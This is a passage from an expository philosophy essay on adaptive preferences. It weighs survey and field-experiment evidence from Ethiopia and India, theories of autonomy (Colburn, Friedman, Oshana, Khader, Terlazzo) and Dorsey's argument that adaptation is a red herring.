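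The comparison is weaker evidence than that, because of how they decided who was deprived. They counted someone as lacking an item if she said that her need for it was "not at all satisfied". Suppose two neighbours have no electricity. Awa wants it badly and says that her need isn't satisfied at all. Rose has stopped thinking about it and says that her needs are more or less met. The survey counts Awa as deprived and Rose as not deprived, although neither has electricity. If Rose also says that electricity isn't essential, she lowers the share of the non-deprived group who call it essential. The more people had adapted in this way, the less likely the comparison would be to detect it.

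Comparing people by what they own avoids this problem. Nandy and Pomati report that Wright and Noble did this in South Africa and found some sign of adaptation, since people who owned an item were more likely to call it a necessity. But people also save up for what they consider necessary, so owning an item may reflect what they already wanted, much as a choice of prints does. And those who went without an item generally said that they couldn't afford it, not that they didn't want it.

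"Don't want" is the more telling answer because it is about the person herself rather than people in general. In Sweden, Halleröd found that people with low incomes gave this answer somewhat more often, though he called the evidence "admittedly weak". He found clearer signs among people whose money troubles had lasted longer. This could be because wants shrink slowly, or because people get tired of telling interviewers that they are too poor to buy things. Results elsewhere are mixed. In Switzerland, Crettaz and Suter found that poor people had adjusted downwards on some measures and not at all on others. In Britain, people who considered themselves poor all the time were more likely than people who had never been poor to call a television, carpets and a fortnightly night out necessities.

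One result from satisfaction surveys fits Sen's contented poor man badly. Burchardt used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same households every year, to compare how satisfied people were with their income. According to Nandy and Pomati, people whose income had fallen over several years were less satisfied than those whose income had stayed the same, while people whose income had risen were no more satisfied. So people adapted more to gains than to losses. But Burchardt's subjects could remember better times, and Sen was worried about people who had never had them. A panel covering a few years of adult life can't show what happened to someone's hopes in childhood. People whose income had risen may also have strongly preferred the higher income, even if they were no more satisfied.

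### Wanting more than one expects

Surveys can separate what people want from what they expect by asking about both. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026), in *The Future in Mind*, did this with 2,112 people in Doba, a remote mountain district of Ethiopia where most people live in extreme poverty. They asked husbands and wives separately what income and wealth they would like to achieve and how much schooling they would like their oldest child to have, and then what levels they thought they would reach in ten years. The table shows average answers before the experiment began, with households sorted by the value of goods such as radios, jewellery and furniture. Money is in US dollars, adjusted for local prices.

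| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income they would like | 18,012 | 21,107 | 27,358 |
| Yearly income they expect | 4,508 | 4,695 | 5,963 |
| Wealth they would like | 9,143 | 11,319 | 17,366 |
| Wealth they expect | 3,981 | 4,688 | 6,084 |
| Years of schooling they would like for the child | 13.9 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Years of schooling they expect | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |

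The poorest third wanted about a third less income than the richest third, but they still wanted four times the income they expected to have. They also hoped their oldest child would get nearly fourteen years of schooling, in a district where men averaged about three years and women one. If they had lowered their wants to fit their prospects, their answers about what they wanted and what they expected should have been much closer.

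A few very high answers pull these averages up. The median person wanted an income of only $4,488, roughly a third of the average for an Ethiopian household. Fruttero, Muller and Calvo-González noted in a 2025 review, which Bernard and colleagues cite, that people tend to give high answers when asked what they would like with no limit attached. Still, the median gap between the income people had and the income they wanted was more than half of that $4,488. The typical respondent also wanted about twice the highest income she thought anyone in her village could have. By Elster's standard, wanting this much more than seemed possible suggests that many people in Doba had not adapted, or not fully.

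The difference between poor and less poor households could also have several explanations. Poverty may have lowered people's aims, or people with high aims may have worked harder and bought more furniture. Schooling may also explain both, since better-educated people in Doba were richer and aimed higher. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change people's options, or their beliefs about those options, and see whether their aims change.

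### Recruiters, councillors and cable television

In a study published in 2012, the economist Robert Jensen had recruiters visit randomly selected villages in rural India for three years to help young women get jobs in business process outsourcing, the industry that runs call centres and back offices for other companies. The industry was so new that hardly anyone in the villages knew about these jobs. During those years, young women in the selected villages were less likely to marry or have children than those elsewhere, and more likely to take a job or get more education or training. They also said they wanted fewer children and wanted to work more steadily throughout their lives.

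A husband or father who had said these women didn't want paid work would have been wrong about many of them. But the recruiters both told the women about the jobs and made them easier to get, so the experiment can't show how much of the response came from the information and how much from the help. It also doesn't show that anyone's underlying ranking changed. Suppose a woman always preferred two children and an office job to four children and no job, but nobody had ever offered her the office job. Before the recruiters came, she might have told an interviewer that she wanted four children, since without a job she saw no reason to have fewer. Afterwards she would say two. Her stated wish would have changed because her options had, but her ranking of the two lives would be the same.

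*Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) examines a 1993 law in India that reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women but brought girls no job offers. The study used 8,453 surveys of adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, and adolescents' own ambitions showed a similar gap. In villages that had had a woman leader for two election cycles, the gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents than in villages where the post had never been reserved.

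Behaviour changed as well. The research centre J-PAL reports that in villages without reserved posts, boys were 6 per cent more likely than girls to attend school, and girls spent 79 more minutes a day on housework. After the second cycle of female leadership, the schooling gap had disappeared and the housework gap was 18 minutes smaller.

Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, and concluded that the leaders mattered mainly as role models. This helps rule out the explanation that girls aimed higher only because better jobs had arrived, but it doesn't show what a role model changes. A girl who had always wanted to stay at school might see a woman running the council and decide that staying was worth an argument with her father. Another might never have thought of a career until she saw a woman with one. Both would report higher aspirations. Parents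 also largely decide how long a girl stays at school, so if a father becomes more ambitious for his daughter, she may get more schooling without wanting anything new.

An experiment in Zambia shows why it matters who decides. The systematic review *Policies and interventions to remove gender-related barriers to girls' school participation* describes how Ashraf and colleagues taught negotiation skills to eighth-grade girls in Lusaka. Fewer of the girls who took the course dropped out, but their attendance and their marks in English and mathematics did not improve. Such a course is more likely to help a girl get something she already wants than to make her want something new, although it might do a little of both if it treats her wishes as worth arguing for.

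The same review covers a study of television by Jensen and Oster, who followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable reached some villages before others. After it arrived, women's attitudes became more egalitarian and fewer girls dropped out of school, while boys' dropout did not change. The researchers found some evidence that seeing life outside the village was the reason, but thought this needed more study. Villages did not get cable at random, so those that got it early may have been changing anyway. A television drama also doesn't make a city career more available to a girl in a village, so if watching it makes her want that career, it may have given her information, a new taste, or both.

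### Four films in Doba

The Ethiopian experiment tested whether changing what people think is possible can affect their lives without giving them money, land or work. In 2010, Bernard and colleagues chose 18 households in each of 64 villages in Doba and divided them at random. They invited husbands and wives in some households to watch four fifteen-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had worked their way out of poverty. One was a flour trader named Teyiba Abdella, who recalled that she used to "work like a donkey". Other households were invited to watch an Ethiopian comedy programme, in case an outing and a film made a difference by themselves, and the rest got no invitation. The screenings were unusual for most people in Doba, since 62 per cent watched television about once a year or less.

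Five years later the researchers found 96 per cent of the households again. Compared with the households that got no invitation, those that had seen the documentaries:

- worked almost an hour more a day on their farms, husband and wife together
- spent about 36 per cent more on their children's education
- owned 29 per cent more durable goods, such as phones and household equipment
- had gone short of food for one and a half fewer weeks in the previous year

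Households that had seen the documentaries did not spend more on everyday consumption. Some of their differences from the comedy group were less clear. For example, they had an average of 0.23 children aged 16 to 20 at school, compared with 0.17 in households that were not invited, but their lead over the comedy group was not statistically significant.

These effects are surprisingly large for an hour of film. Bernard and colleagues are cautious about applying them elsewhere, because they chose a district where a screening would be memorable. Other researchers have since tried similar videos and longer courses meant to raise people's ambitions, and the short-term results have been mixed. The Doba study is the first experiment of this kind to follow people for more than two years, so nobody yet knows whether its long-term effects would appear in a town where everyone has a phone.

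Five years after the screening, people who had seen the documentaries also wanted and expected more than either of the other groups. The increases right after the screening and six months later were smaller and less certain. The researchers looked for other explanations and found no change in people's patience, willingness to take risks, persistence or beliefs about how well new farming technology pays. Viewers did become more inclined to think that they, rather than fate, controlled their lives, but this had worn off by the five-year survey.

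Elster expected that people released from adaptation might become frustrated, and some economists have warned that raising hopes too far could lead people to give up. Neither happened in Doba. Viewers worked more and were, if anything, slightly happier with their lives. The documentaries may have helped by showing goals within reach, such as opening a shop or buying a water pump, whereas a film about millionaires in Addis Ababa might have had a different effect.

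### Old wants or new ones?

After the documentaries, both people's expectations and their answers about what they would like rose. This is some evidence that the films changed people's wants as well as their expectations. If the films had changed only what people believed they could get, their answers about what they would like should have stayed the same.

How strong this evidence is depends on how people understood the question. Bernard and colleagues asked what people would like to achieve, and they say the answers come close to the most that people believe is possible. A farmer who had always wanted a tin-roofed house might not mention it until she thought she could build one, so her answer would change although her desire hadn't. A better test would be to ask her which of several lives she would choose if money and other people's opinions were no obstacle. If her answer was the same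 before and after the film, the film would have changed only her sense of what was possible.

The slow growth of aspirations in Doba doesn't settle the question either. If people had merely learned that something was possible, they might have revised their answers right after the screening. Bernard and colleagues suggest that people instead tried something small, saw it work and aimed higher. They could have been gaining the confidence to pursue an old wish or forming a new one. Hard work may also have made the viewers richer, and they may then have wanted more because richer people generally do. In that case, the higher aspirations measured after five years would be partly a result of the new prosperity rather than its cause.

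Asking people afterwards whether they had always wanted these things would not help much. A woman who has taken an office job and put off her marriage has given something up, and the free-choice experiments suggest that she may come to like her choice more because she made it. She might sincerely but mistakenly say that she had always wanted to work.

None of these field experiments included anything like Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back from the city, though researchers could sometimes run one without cruelty because some opportunities end anyway. Recruiters stop visiting when a project ends, and a council seat reserved for a woman at one election may be open to men at the next. Researchers could return to such villages and ask the young women who missed their chance what they would still choose. If they still wanted the jobs years after the last recruiter had left, it would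 be hard to say that they had wanted them only because they were on offer. If they had lost interest, their wants would have shrunk when their options narrowed, as well as grown when their options widened.

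## Is an adapted preference less the person's own?

Even if a study showed that Jayamma's wants had shrunk to fit her prospects, we would need a further argument to show that they deserve less weight. Every want has some cause, and nobody discounts a woman's love of fish stew because she grew up by the sea. Many philosophers argue that an adapted want is not fully the person's own. They appeal to autonomy, or self-government, which means acting on one's own motives and values.

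Elster took this view but admitted that he couldn't complete the argument. He could list processes that undermine autonomy, such as adapting to what is possible, conforming to others, or wanting something merely because it is out of reach. He had no criterion for an autonomous want, so he counted any want that such processes hadn't produced as autonomous. His list doesn't explain why the fox's preference should be ruled out but not that of the woman with the fish stew, who also came to like what she could get.

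### Influences that have to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy and tries to supply the missing reason. An autonomous person decides for herself what to want. Adaptation interferes with this through what Colburn calls covert influence, in which her preference has an explanation she is necessarily unaware of.

The word "necessarily" matters here because people often don't know why they like what they like, and could find out without much changing. But if the fox admitted to himself that he had given up on the grapes only to feel better, his frustration would come back, so his change of mind works only while he thinks something is wrong with the grapes.

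This separates adaptation from character planning. A Stoic who trains herself not to want wealth knows why she no longer wants it. Colburn allows that if she fails to change her desires herself, she might even go to an expert who can alter people's preferences without their noticing. She won't know how his techniques work on her, but she knowingly decided to let him use them.

Many women in poverty pass Colburn's test. Vasanti could say exactly why she stayed with her husband, and saying it did not make her leave. If Jayamma can admit to herself that she puts up with her wage because she won't find better work, and still put up with it, her acceptance doesn't depend on hiding the reason from herself. Colburn's account applies to her only if she has persuaded herself that she never cared about the money.

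A harder case is someone who sees her situation clearly and deliberately tries to want less. David Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation when a person tries to get rid of desires that have become painful because of a drastic loss of options. He worried that Elster couldn't distinguish it from character planning. A woman whose family will never let her travel may knowingly decide to stop wanting to. She hides nothing from herself, so Colburn doesn't object to how she became content, though he allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. He claims only that independence requires freedom from covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything more.

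### Causes and reasons

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, the philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) doubts that there is anything wrong even with a preference that arose covertly. He argues that Colburn blurs two meanings of "reason", what caused someone to like a thing and what she thinks is good about it. A woman might find out that she likes a brand of ice cream because an advertisement planted an association in her mind, laugh, and go on buying the ice cream because it tastes good.

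Bruckner also distinguishes what started a preference from what keeps it going. A man might take up hill walking at twenty because he can't afford the cinema, and still be walking at sixty because he likes the quiet. His early poverty explains why he started, but it is no reason to criticize what he wants now.

Bruckner argues that an adapted preference gives a person reasons to act, like any other preference, as long as she would endorse it if she reflected on it, whether or not she has actually done so. After reading Colburn, he added that she should consider how the preference arose as well as what it is for. A fox who realised that he had talked himself out of wanting grapes might feel foolish and want them again, in which case his indifference fails the test. It passes if he decides that he is content with blackberries.

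Bruckner thinks Colburn may be sympathetic to a similar condition, on which a hidden cause makes a preference defective only if the person would disown the preference on discovering it. If so, the two disagree little. Colburn could also reply that an influence someone can discover and not mind was never covert in his sense, because she was not necessarily unaware of it. That would protect his theory from the ice cream example. But then an observer could not call the fox's preference defective without first telling him the truth and seeing whether he went back to the vine.

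### The wife who stays and the wife who defers

Bruckner's test resembles procedural theories of autonomy, which hold that a preference is a person's own if it survives the right kind of critical reflection, whatever the preference is for. In Marilyn Friedman's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a woman acts autonomously when she acts on wants she has endorsed after reflecting on herself. This reflection can draw on feelings and imagination, and it need not be deliberate or even conscious.

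Friedman applies this to women who stay with violent partners. A woman might stay because her religion teaches that marriage is for life. Friedman counts her preference as autonomous if that teaching is what she "really cares about", even if she has adapted to having nowhere else to go. She may even realise that staying will leave her with less control over her life later, and consider her vows more important. Friedman warns that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about, though not a worthless one. She also thinks the woman is autonomous, but less so than someone who rejects the norms that hold her back.

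That last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. If only the process of reflection matters, two women who reflect equally well should be equally autonomous, whichever norms they end up with. Friedman seems to let what they decide affect how autonomous she judges them to be.

Approval on reflection may also fail to show that a desire is a person's own, because a hypnotist could implant both the desire and her wholehearted approval of it. To deal with such cases, John Christman looks at the history of a desire. In the later version of his account, a desire is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it if she thought about how she came to have it. Paul Benson objected to the earlier version that people absorb some norms so deeply that they would not have resisted them even if they had been aware of the process. This is awkward for anyone worried about adaptation,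 because the people who have adapted most thoroughly will pass such a test most easily.

Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, without giving weight to the friends she leaves behind. She isn't trading favours, since he does not defer to her in other matters. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She also seems entirely happy. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife may well be autonomous on Harry Frankfurt's influential theory, which requires wholehearted identification with one's desires.

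Hill thinks the Deferential Wife isn't autonomous, because she fails to respect herself as her husband's moral equal. Substantive theories such as his limit what an autonomous person can want or how she can regard herself. In the strong versions, nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient, however carefully she has thought about it. Susan Babbitt adds that more information and clearer reasoning would not help the Deferential Wife, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. She would have to change her sense of herself before she could choose differently.

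Critics reply that Hill and Babbitt confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. People can make bad decisions that are still their own. A strong theory would also seem to imply that a monk who vows obedience to his abbot does not govern himself, unless someone can explain why his obedience is compatible with self-respect and the wife's is not.

Weaker substantive theories avoid this by leaving people free to want what they like, as long as they have the right attitude to themselves. Benson describes an imaginative, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her outbursts as a sign of mental instability. Because she trusts him and the medical profession, she comes to think she is incompetent to run her life. Her reasoning is sound, given what she has good grounds to believe, but Benson says she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what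 she does. But a woman who is thoroughly confident about deferring to men would pass Benson's test.

### Looking at the options

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum separated good from bad adaptation without relying on autonomy. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible, and is better off for it. Nussbaum explained that nobody is entitled to fly, whereas people are entitled to certain central goods, such as education and health care.

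Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, thinks that Nussbaum shows people only part of the respect they deserve. Nussbaum does not want to force anyone to use the opportunities on her list, so she respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions. But if someone rejects an item on the list, the state still regards her way of life as defective. Terlazzo wants an account that condemns unjust conditions without ranking the ways of life people adopt under them.

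Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, sets a standard for the options a person has rather than for the one she prefers, an approach she calls "indirectly substantive". Take two nuns in the same convent who both want to stay. One gave up a career in medicine to enter. The other came at fourteen because her parents couldn't feed her, and has never had anywhere else to live. On Terlazzo's account, the second nun may lack sufficient autonomy even though she wants exactly what the first one wants. The problem is her circumstances, so nobody has to judge a life of prayer to be bad. Sufficient autonomy also requires that a person has considered her preference with better alternatives in view, so living in a rich country isn't enough.

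Terlazzo avoids judging what the second nun chose, but still has to judge whether the alternatives she turned down were good enough. If she could have become a maid in a hard household, or married a man she disliked, Terlazzo would presumably say that these don't count. The nun might disagree about the marriage.

Marina Oshana goes further and makes social conditions part of what autonomy is. Suppose two housewives both approve of being submissive and reached that view through the same thoughts and feelings. One could leave, but the other lives in a society that gives her no way out. For Oshana, the first is more autonomous. She argues that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. A wife in the same position who longed for independence would also lack autonomy.

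### Ruth and Clara

It helps to apply all these theories to the same people. Ruth and Clara belong to a strict religious community, and each leaves all the big decisions about money, housing and children to her husband. Both say they wouldn't want it any other way. A wife who refused would lose her home and most of her friends, and both women would probably want more say if they had grown up elsewhere. Ruth has thought about this for years. She has argued with a cousin who left, she knows her upbringing influenced her, and she has concluded that she is living as God wants. It has never occurred to Clara that a marriage could work differently.

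| Whose theory | Is Ruth's preference her own? | Is Clara's? |
|---|---|---|
| Colburn | Yes, as far as hidden influence goes | No, if she could keep it only by not knowing its cause |
| Friedman | Yes, she has endorsed it | Doubtful, unless she has endorsed it without noticing |
| Hill | No, if she thinks herself less than her husband's equal | No, on the same condition |
| Benson | Yes, if she thinks herself fit to answer for her conduct | Yes, on the same condition |
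| Terlazzo | Not sufficiently, without a decent alternative | Not sufficiently, for the same reason |
| Oshana | No, her husband controls her life | No, for the same reason |
| Bruckner | It gives her reasons like any other | The same, if she would endorse it on reflection |

Westlund imagines a similar pair, two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. One is willing to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if they never persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first autonomous. Ruth would count as autonomous, since she has argued the matter with her cousin, while Clara might or might not, depending on how she reacts when somebody first challenges her.

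Ruth's years of thought make no difference on Hill's or Oshana's theory. That seems unfair to her, because it is hard to see what more she could do to make the preference her own, short of giving it up. Her reflection does count for Friedman and Westlund. But they discount Clara's preference because she hasn't reflected on it, and lack of reflection has little to do with hardship. A rich woman who has never asked herself why she wants a large house is as unreflective as Clara. If lack of reflection makes a preference count for less, then most of what most people want counts for less, and adaptation isn't a special problem.

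Bruckner can treat Clara and the rich woman alike, since either woman's preference may pass the test if she would endorse it on reflection. But it is hard to find out whether she would. If a researcher asks Clara why she lives as she does, Clara may begin to think about it for the first time, and her answer next month may differ from the one she would have given yesterday. Ruth's careful answers could sound to a stranger like something she learnt in church.

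So someone who thinks that Clara's preference is less her own than the rich woman's needs to find a fault that only Clara's has. The obvious one is that Clara had no good alternative. This brings us back to Terlazzo and Oshana, and it is the point Serene Khader and Uma Narayan dispute.

### Bargaining with few options

Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. The women know that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also see advantages, such as a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Some of their income comes from a shrine, which attracts money partly because of the women's visible purity. Narayan says they have "real stakes" in the custom, and she objects to treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

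The Pirzadi women are bargaining, giving something up to get something in return, on terms they would not have chosen. An outsider who describes this as a failure of self-government has misunderstood it, and may do harm if she acts on that view. If she managed to abolish the veil, the family might also lose its income. Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody is literally coercing her. Ruth's and Clara's choices would both count as autonomous by this standard, as long as the threat of losing their homes doesn't amount to literal coercion.

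In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues against theories like Oshana's, which make decent social conditions part of autonomy itself. She does not object here to theories on which oppression only makes it harder for people to think for themselves. Feminists have different intuitions about autonomy, so she judges definitions by what follows from using them rather than by how well they fit intuitions. Feminists want a concept of autonomy to describe a character worth having and to limit interference in people's lives, and Khader argues that theories like Oshana's do both badly.

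Khader's example for the first job is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, watches her figure, buys expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable. This takes time and money, and it may reinforce the expectation that women like her should do it. It also gets her better cases and promotions. If autonomy requires using whatever opportunities for success her society offers, Lydia should keep straightening her hair. If it requires living as she could in a fairer society, she should ignore these expectations and accept the damage to her career. Khader finds neither piece of advice acceptable, because the first helps keep women like Lydia subordinate and the second makes her bear the burden of an injustice she didn't cause.

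The second job matters more for adaptive preferences. People usually appeal to autonomy to defend the right to run one's own life. If autonomy consists partly in living under fair conditions, then oppressed people have a weaker claim to run their own lives than their oppressors do. An official could no longer reject coercing them as a violation of their autonomy, because they would have too little of it to violate. He might even argue that coercion would give them more, by pushing them into better conditions. And if new opportunities can make up for lost self-government, it is easy to overlook what people lose. Lydia may have come to enjoy doing her hair, and a reform that took this away would be a loss to her even if it was good for women in general.

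Defenders of these theories have several replies. Natalie Stoljar says that women need the freedom to act against oppressive norms, and that this requires giving them opportunities, not forcing them to act. Khader doubts that opportunity and compulsion are so easy to separate. For example, the opportunity to avoid rubella depends on most people being vaccinated, and compulsion may be the best way to achieve that. She also asks why having an opportunity should make someone autonomous if the point is to live an autonomous life, which would mean using the opportunity.

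Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three parts: having the opportunities to direct one's life, having the skills to do so, and regarding oneself as entitled to. On this view, the Pirzadi women could lack opportunities while having plenty of skill and self-respect, and a reformer would have no excuse for overriding their judgement. Khader thinks this helps, but Mackenzie still has to explain why a person's judgement should win when it conflicts with giving her more opportunities. If the answer is that judging for oneself is the core of autonomy, then opportunities don't seem to be part of autonomy. Khader imagines a girl who misreads a room number and ends up in an advanced maths class that sexism had kept her out of. The girl has gained an opportunity, but it would be odd to say that she exercised her autonomy in gaining it.

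Oshana replies that a definition of autonomy takes nothing away from oppressed people, since their conditions are what limit them. She accepts that strong intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a person's autonomy from that person's own choices. Others have argued that one can say a person lacks autonomy without disrespecting her. Khader answers that autonomy is a term philosophers use for a purpose, and that they can choose between reasonable definitions by looking at what people will do with them.

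This last argument is weaker if there is already a fact about whether Ruth governs her own life, because a description can be true and still have bad consequences when officials use it. Khader also makes a simpler point, which I find more persuasive, that the word "opportunity" already covers what Oshana wants to say.

A woman who can't earn, travel alone or keep her children after a divorce is badly treated, and we can say so without claiming that her preferences aren't her own. Terlazzo's account faces a milder version of the same difficulty. Terlazzo blames the second nun's circumstances rather than her way of life, but an official who reads that the nun is "insufficiently autonomous" may still conclude that he needn't listen to her.

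Narayan's minimal test protects people from that official, but it is too easy to pass to be much use for anything else. Both the Deferential Wife and the doctor's wife who has lost confidence in her own judgement pass it. Perhaps nobody should overrule either of them. But a friend who wanted to know whether the doctor's wife was happy to leave everything to her husband would be unwise to take her word for it, at least until the wife had spent some time with people who didn't treat her as ill.

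## Does getting what one has adapted to want make a life go better?

A want can have a bad history and still be worth satisfying. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, imagines Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is free of them now and still loves the game. Although her parents gave her this love by exploiting her, stopping her from playing would harm her. So Clara may still gain something from getting what she wants, even if her deference to her husband is less her own than it might be.

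### Wanting less or having more

The desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Part of its appeal is that nobody else decides what is good for her. But a woman who wants a higher wage can make her desires match her life either by getting the wage or by ceasing to want it. If only that match matters, the two outcomes are equally good for her, and a kiln owner could benefit his workers by talking them out of wanting a rise.

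Whether the theory implies this depends on how it adds up desires. Suppose a worker wants a fair wage with strength 8 and the company of her workmates with strength 3, and gets only the company. One version measures her well-being by the share of her desires that are fulfilled, weighted by strength. Another subtracts the strength of her frustrated desires from the strength of her fulfilled ones.

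| | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Share fulfilled | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 3 | 8 | 27% | −5 |
| She stops wanting a fair wage | 3 | 0 | 100% | 3 |
| She gets a fair wage | 11 | 0 | 100% | 11 |
| She stops wanting a fair wage and comes to love her present job with strength 8 | 11 | 0 | 100% | 11 |

If the share of desires satisfied is what counts, giving up the desire for a fair wage is as good as getting one. On the second version, giving up is better than frustration but much worse than a fair wage, because a desire the worker no longer has adds nothing. Elster saw this difference between disparaging what one lacks and learning to appreciate what one has. So a desire theorist can reject the idea that wanting less is as good as having more. The theorist has more trouble with the last row, where the worker has replaced her old desire with an equally strong one for the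 life she already leads.

Few people adapt that completely. Wages buy food and medicine, and a woman who no longer minds her low pay still wants her sick child to recover. A desire theorist can say that poverty is bad for her because it frustrates other desires like this one. That is a good answer in many real cases, but it implies that deprivation harms a person less the more of her desires adapt, which is what Sen objected to. Some desire theorists therefore count only idealised desires, the ones a person would have under better conditions, such as full information.

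### Measuring a life against a list

Nussbaum's answer is that some things matter whether or not a person wants them. In *Women and Human Development*, published in 2000, she lists ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence at home
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or forming and pursuing one's own idea of a good life
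- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings, which includes seeking work on equal terms with others

Vasanti lacked bodily integrity while her husband beat her, and Jayamma could not seek work on equal terms. Both statements are true whatever the women felt, so we can make them without knowing whether the women had adapted.

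Nussbaum offers the list as a basis for political principles. It states what every citizen can claim, which is not quite a theory of how well a life goes. A man may have a right to vote and be no better off for using it. To draw conclusions about well-being from the list, we have to add that these goods improve a person's life even if she doesn't care about them. This is easier to believe about health than about play. A healthy recluse who happily spends his days repairing clocks has little affiliation with anyone, and a desire theorist will ask how more of it would be good *for him* if he were indifferent to it.

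Breakey suggests one way to find out what belongs on such a list. People adapt to some losses, but other losses leave them passive and hopeless. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven says that needs "mark the limits of human adaptability", so researchers might identify needs by looking for losses that people can't adjust to. This would give the list some empirical support, but it would probably also shorten it. If girls can grow up contented without schooling, the method gives no reason to include education, and Nussbaum wanted a list partly to protect people who are contented without such things.

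Khader builds an objective standard into her definition of adaptive preferences. In her 2011 book, a preference counts as adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person formed it under conditions hostile to flourishing. It should also be one that people might give up if they examined it and their conditions improved. A poor woman's fondness for cheap tea is not adaptive, because it does her no harm. Neither is a rich man's gambling habit, because he acquired it in comfort. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it.

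### Is adaptation what makes the preference bad?

Khader's definition refers both to what a preference is for and to how it arose. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that how a preference arose does nothing to explain what might be wrong with it. Dorsey takes no position on whether anything is wrong with the preferences philosophers usually discuss under this heading, but says that if something is, it can't be that they are adaptive.

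The argument relies on two tests for any explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. First, the explanation must show why they are suspect when preferences formed by other accidents of upbringing are not. In a version of Dorsey's trombone example, a man loves the trombone because it was the instrument his school happened to have. If the school had had a spare cello instead, he would have become a cellist. Nobody thinks playing the trombone does him less good because of this. Second, the explanation must make adaptation itself relevant, because adaptation isn't the problem if the preference would be just as bad without it.

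Dorsey considers five candidates for what is wrong with adaptive preferences. An obvious one is that people with adaptive preferences want things that are objectively bad for them. This separates the trombonist from a woman who accepts beatings, since playing the trombone isn't objectively bad. But a rich man who has every opportunity and wants to drink himself to death also wants something bad, and his preference is no better for not being adaptive. If objective badness is the fault, we can explain what is wrong with both preferences without mentioning adaptation.

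Lack of autonomy has problems as an explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences, however one defines it. If a preference isn't autonomous because circumstances produced it without the person's consent, the trombonist's isn't autonomous either. A narrower definition can avoid this result, such as Colburn's, which objects only to influences that have to stay hidden from the person to work. But vanity or a clever advertisement can also work this way, and a woman can knowingly adapt to her prospects. The problem would then be the concealment, and adaptation would be one of several ways it comes about.

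Perhaps the trouble with adaptive preferences is a bias towards what is likely, such as Kay and colleagues found in judgements of political outcomes. The probability of a result is no evidence that it is good. This explanation keeps adaptation relevant, but it also counts against preferences that seem perfectly healthy. In a version of Dorsey's example, a woman who develops diabetes can no longer eat cake whenever she likes and stay well. After a year or two she has lost interest in cake and prefers nuts. Her tastes have moved towards what she can have, and she is better off. The example also refutes the suggestion that adaptation is bad in itself.

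That leaves Khader's mixed view, which considers both how a preference formed and whether it conflicts with flourishing. Two women might eat too little for different reasons. One grew up in a house where the girls ate what the boys left, and she now prefers to serve herself last and least. The other grew up with plenty and took up a punishing diet from a magazine. Only the first has an adaptive preference by Khader's definition. But if both are equally hungry, weak and ill, satisfying the preference seems equally bad for both. The conflict with flourishing explains the harm, and the first woman's upbringing adds nothing to it.

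Khader could accept this and keep her definition, because she wrote it for development workers, who have to decide what to do. The origin of a preference can matter a great deal for changing it, even if it has nothing to do with why the preference is harmful. The first woman may start eating properly if there is more food and someone at the table treats her as an equal, but more food won't help the second.

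Dorsey's argument seems right about what *makes* an adaptive preference bad, provided that we agree that the trombonist's and the diabetic's preferences are innocent. It is compatible with the weaker claim that adaptation is a reason to trust a preference less as *evidence*. If a woman would have come to prefer housework whether or not it suited her, her preference is poor evidence that it does. The trombonist is not a counterexample to this claim. His love of the trombone is equally poor evidence that it suits him better than the cello would have, but nobody minds because it matters little which instrument suits him better. The weaker claim does require well-being to consist in something other than satisfying present preferences, such as happiness or flourishing. If getting what she now wants is simply what it is for the woman's life to go well, her preference isn't evidence of anything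 further, so it can't be unreliable evidence.

### New rankings and old reasons

Dorsey's critics can also look for a fault in how the person reasons. Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. Someone who plans her character also revises her reasons, so if she gives up wanting a grand house, she comes to care less about space and display in general. The fox in the fable has changed his ranking of one bunch of grapes, but he still likes sweet fruit, and nothing else he cares about explains why he should pass up this bunch.

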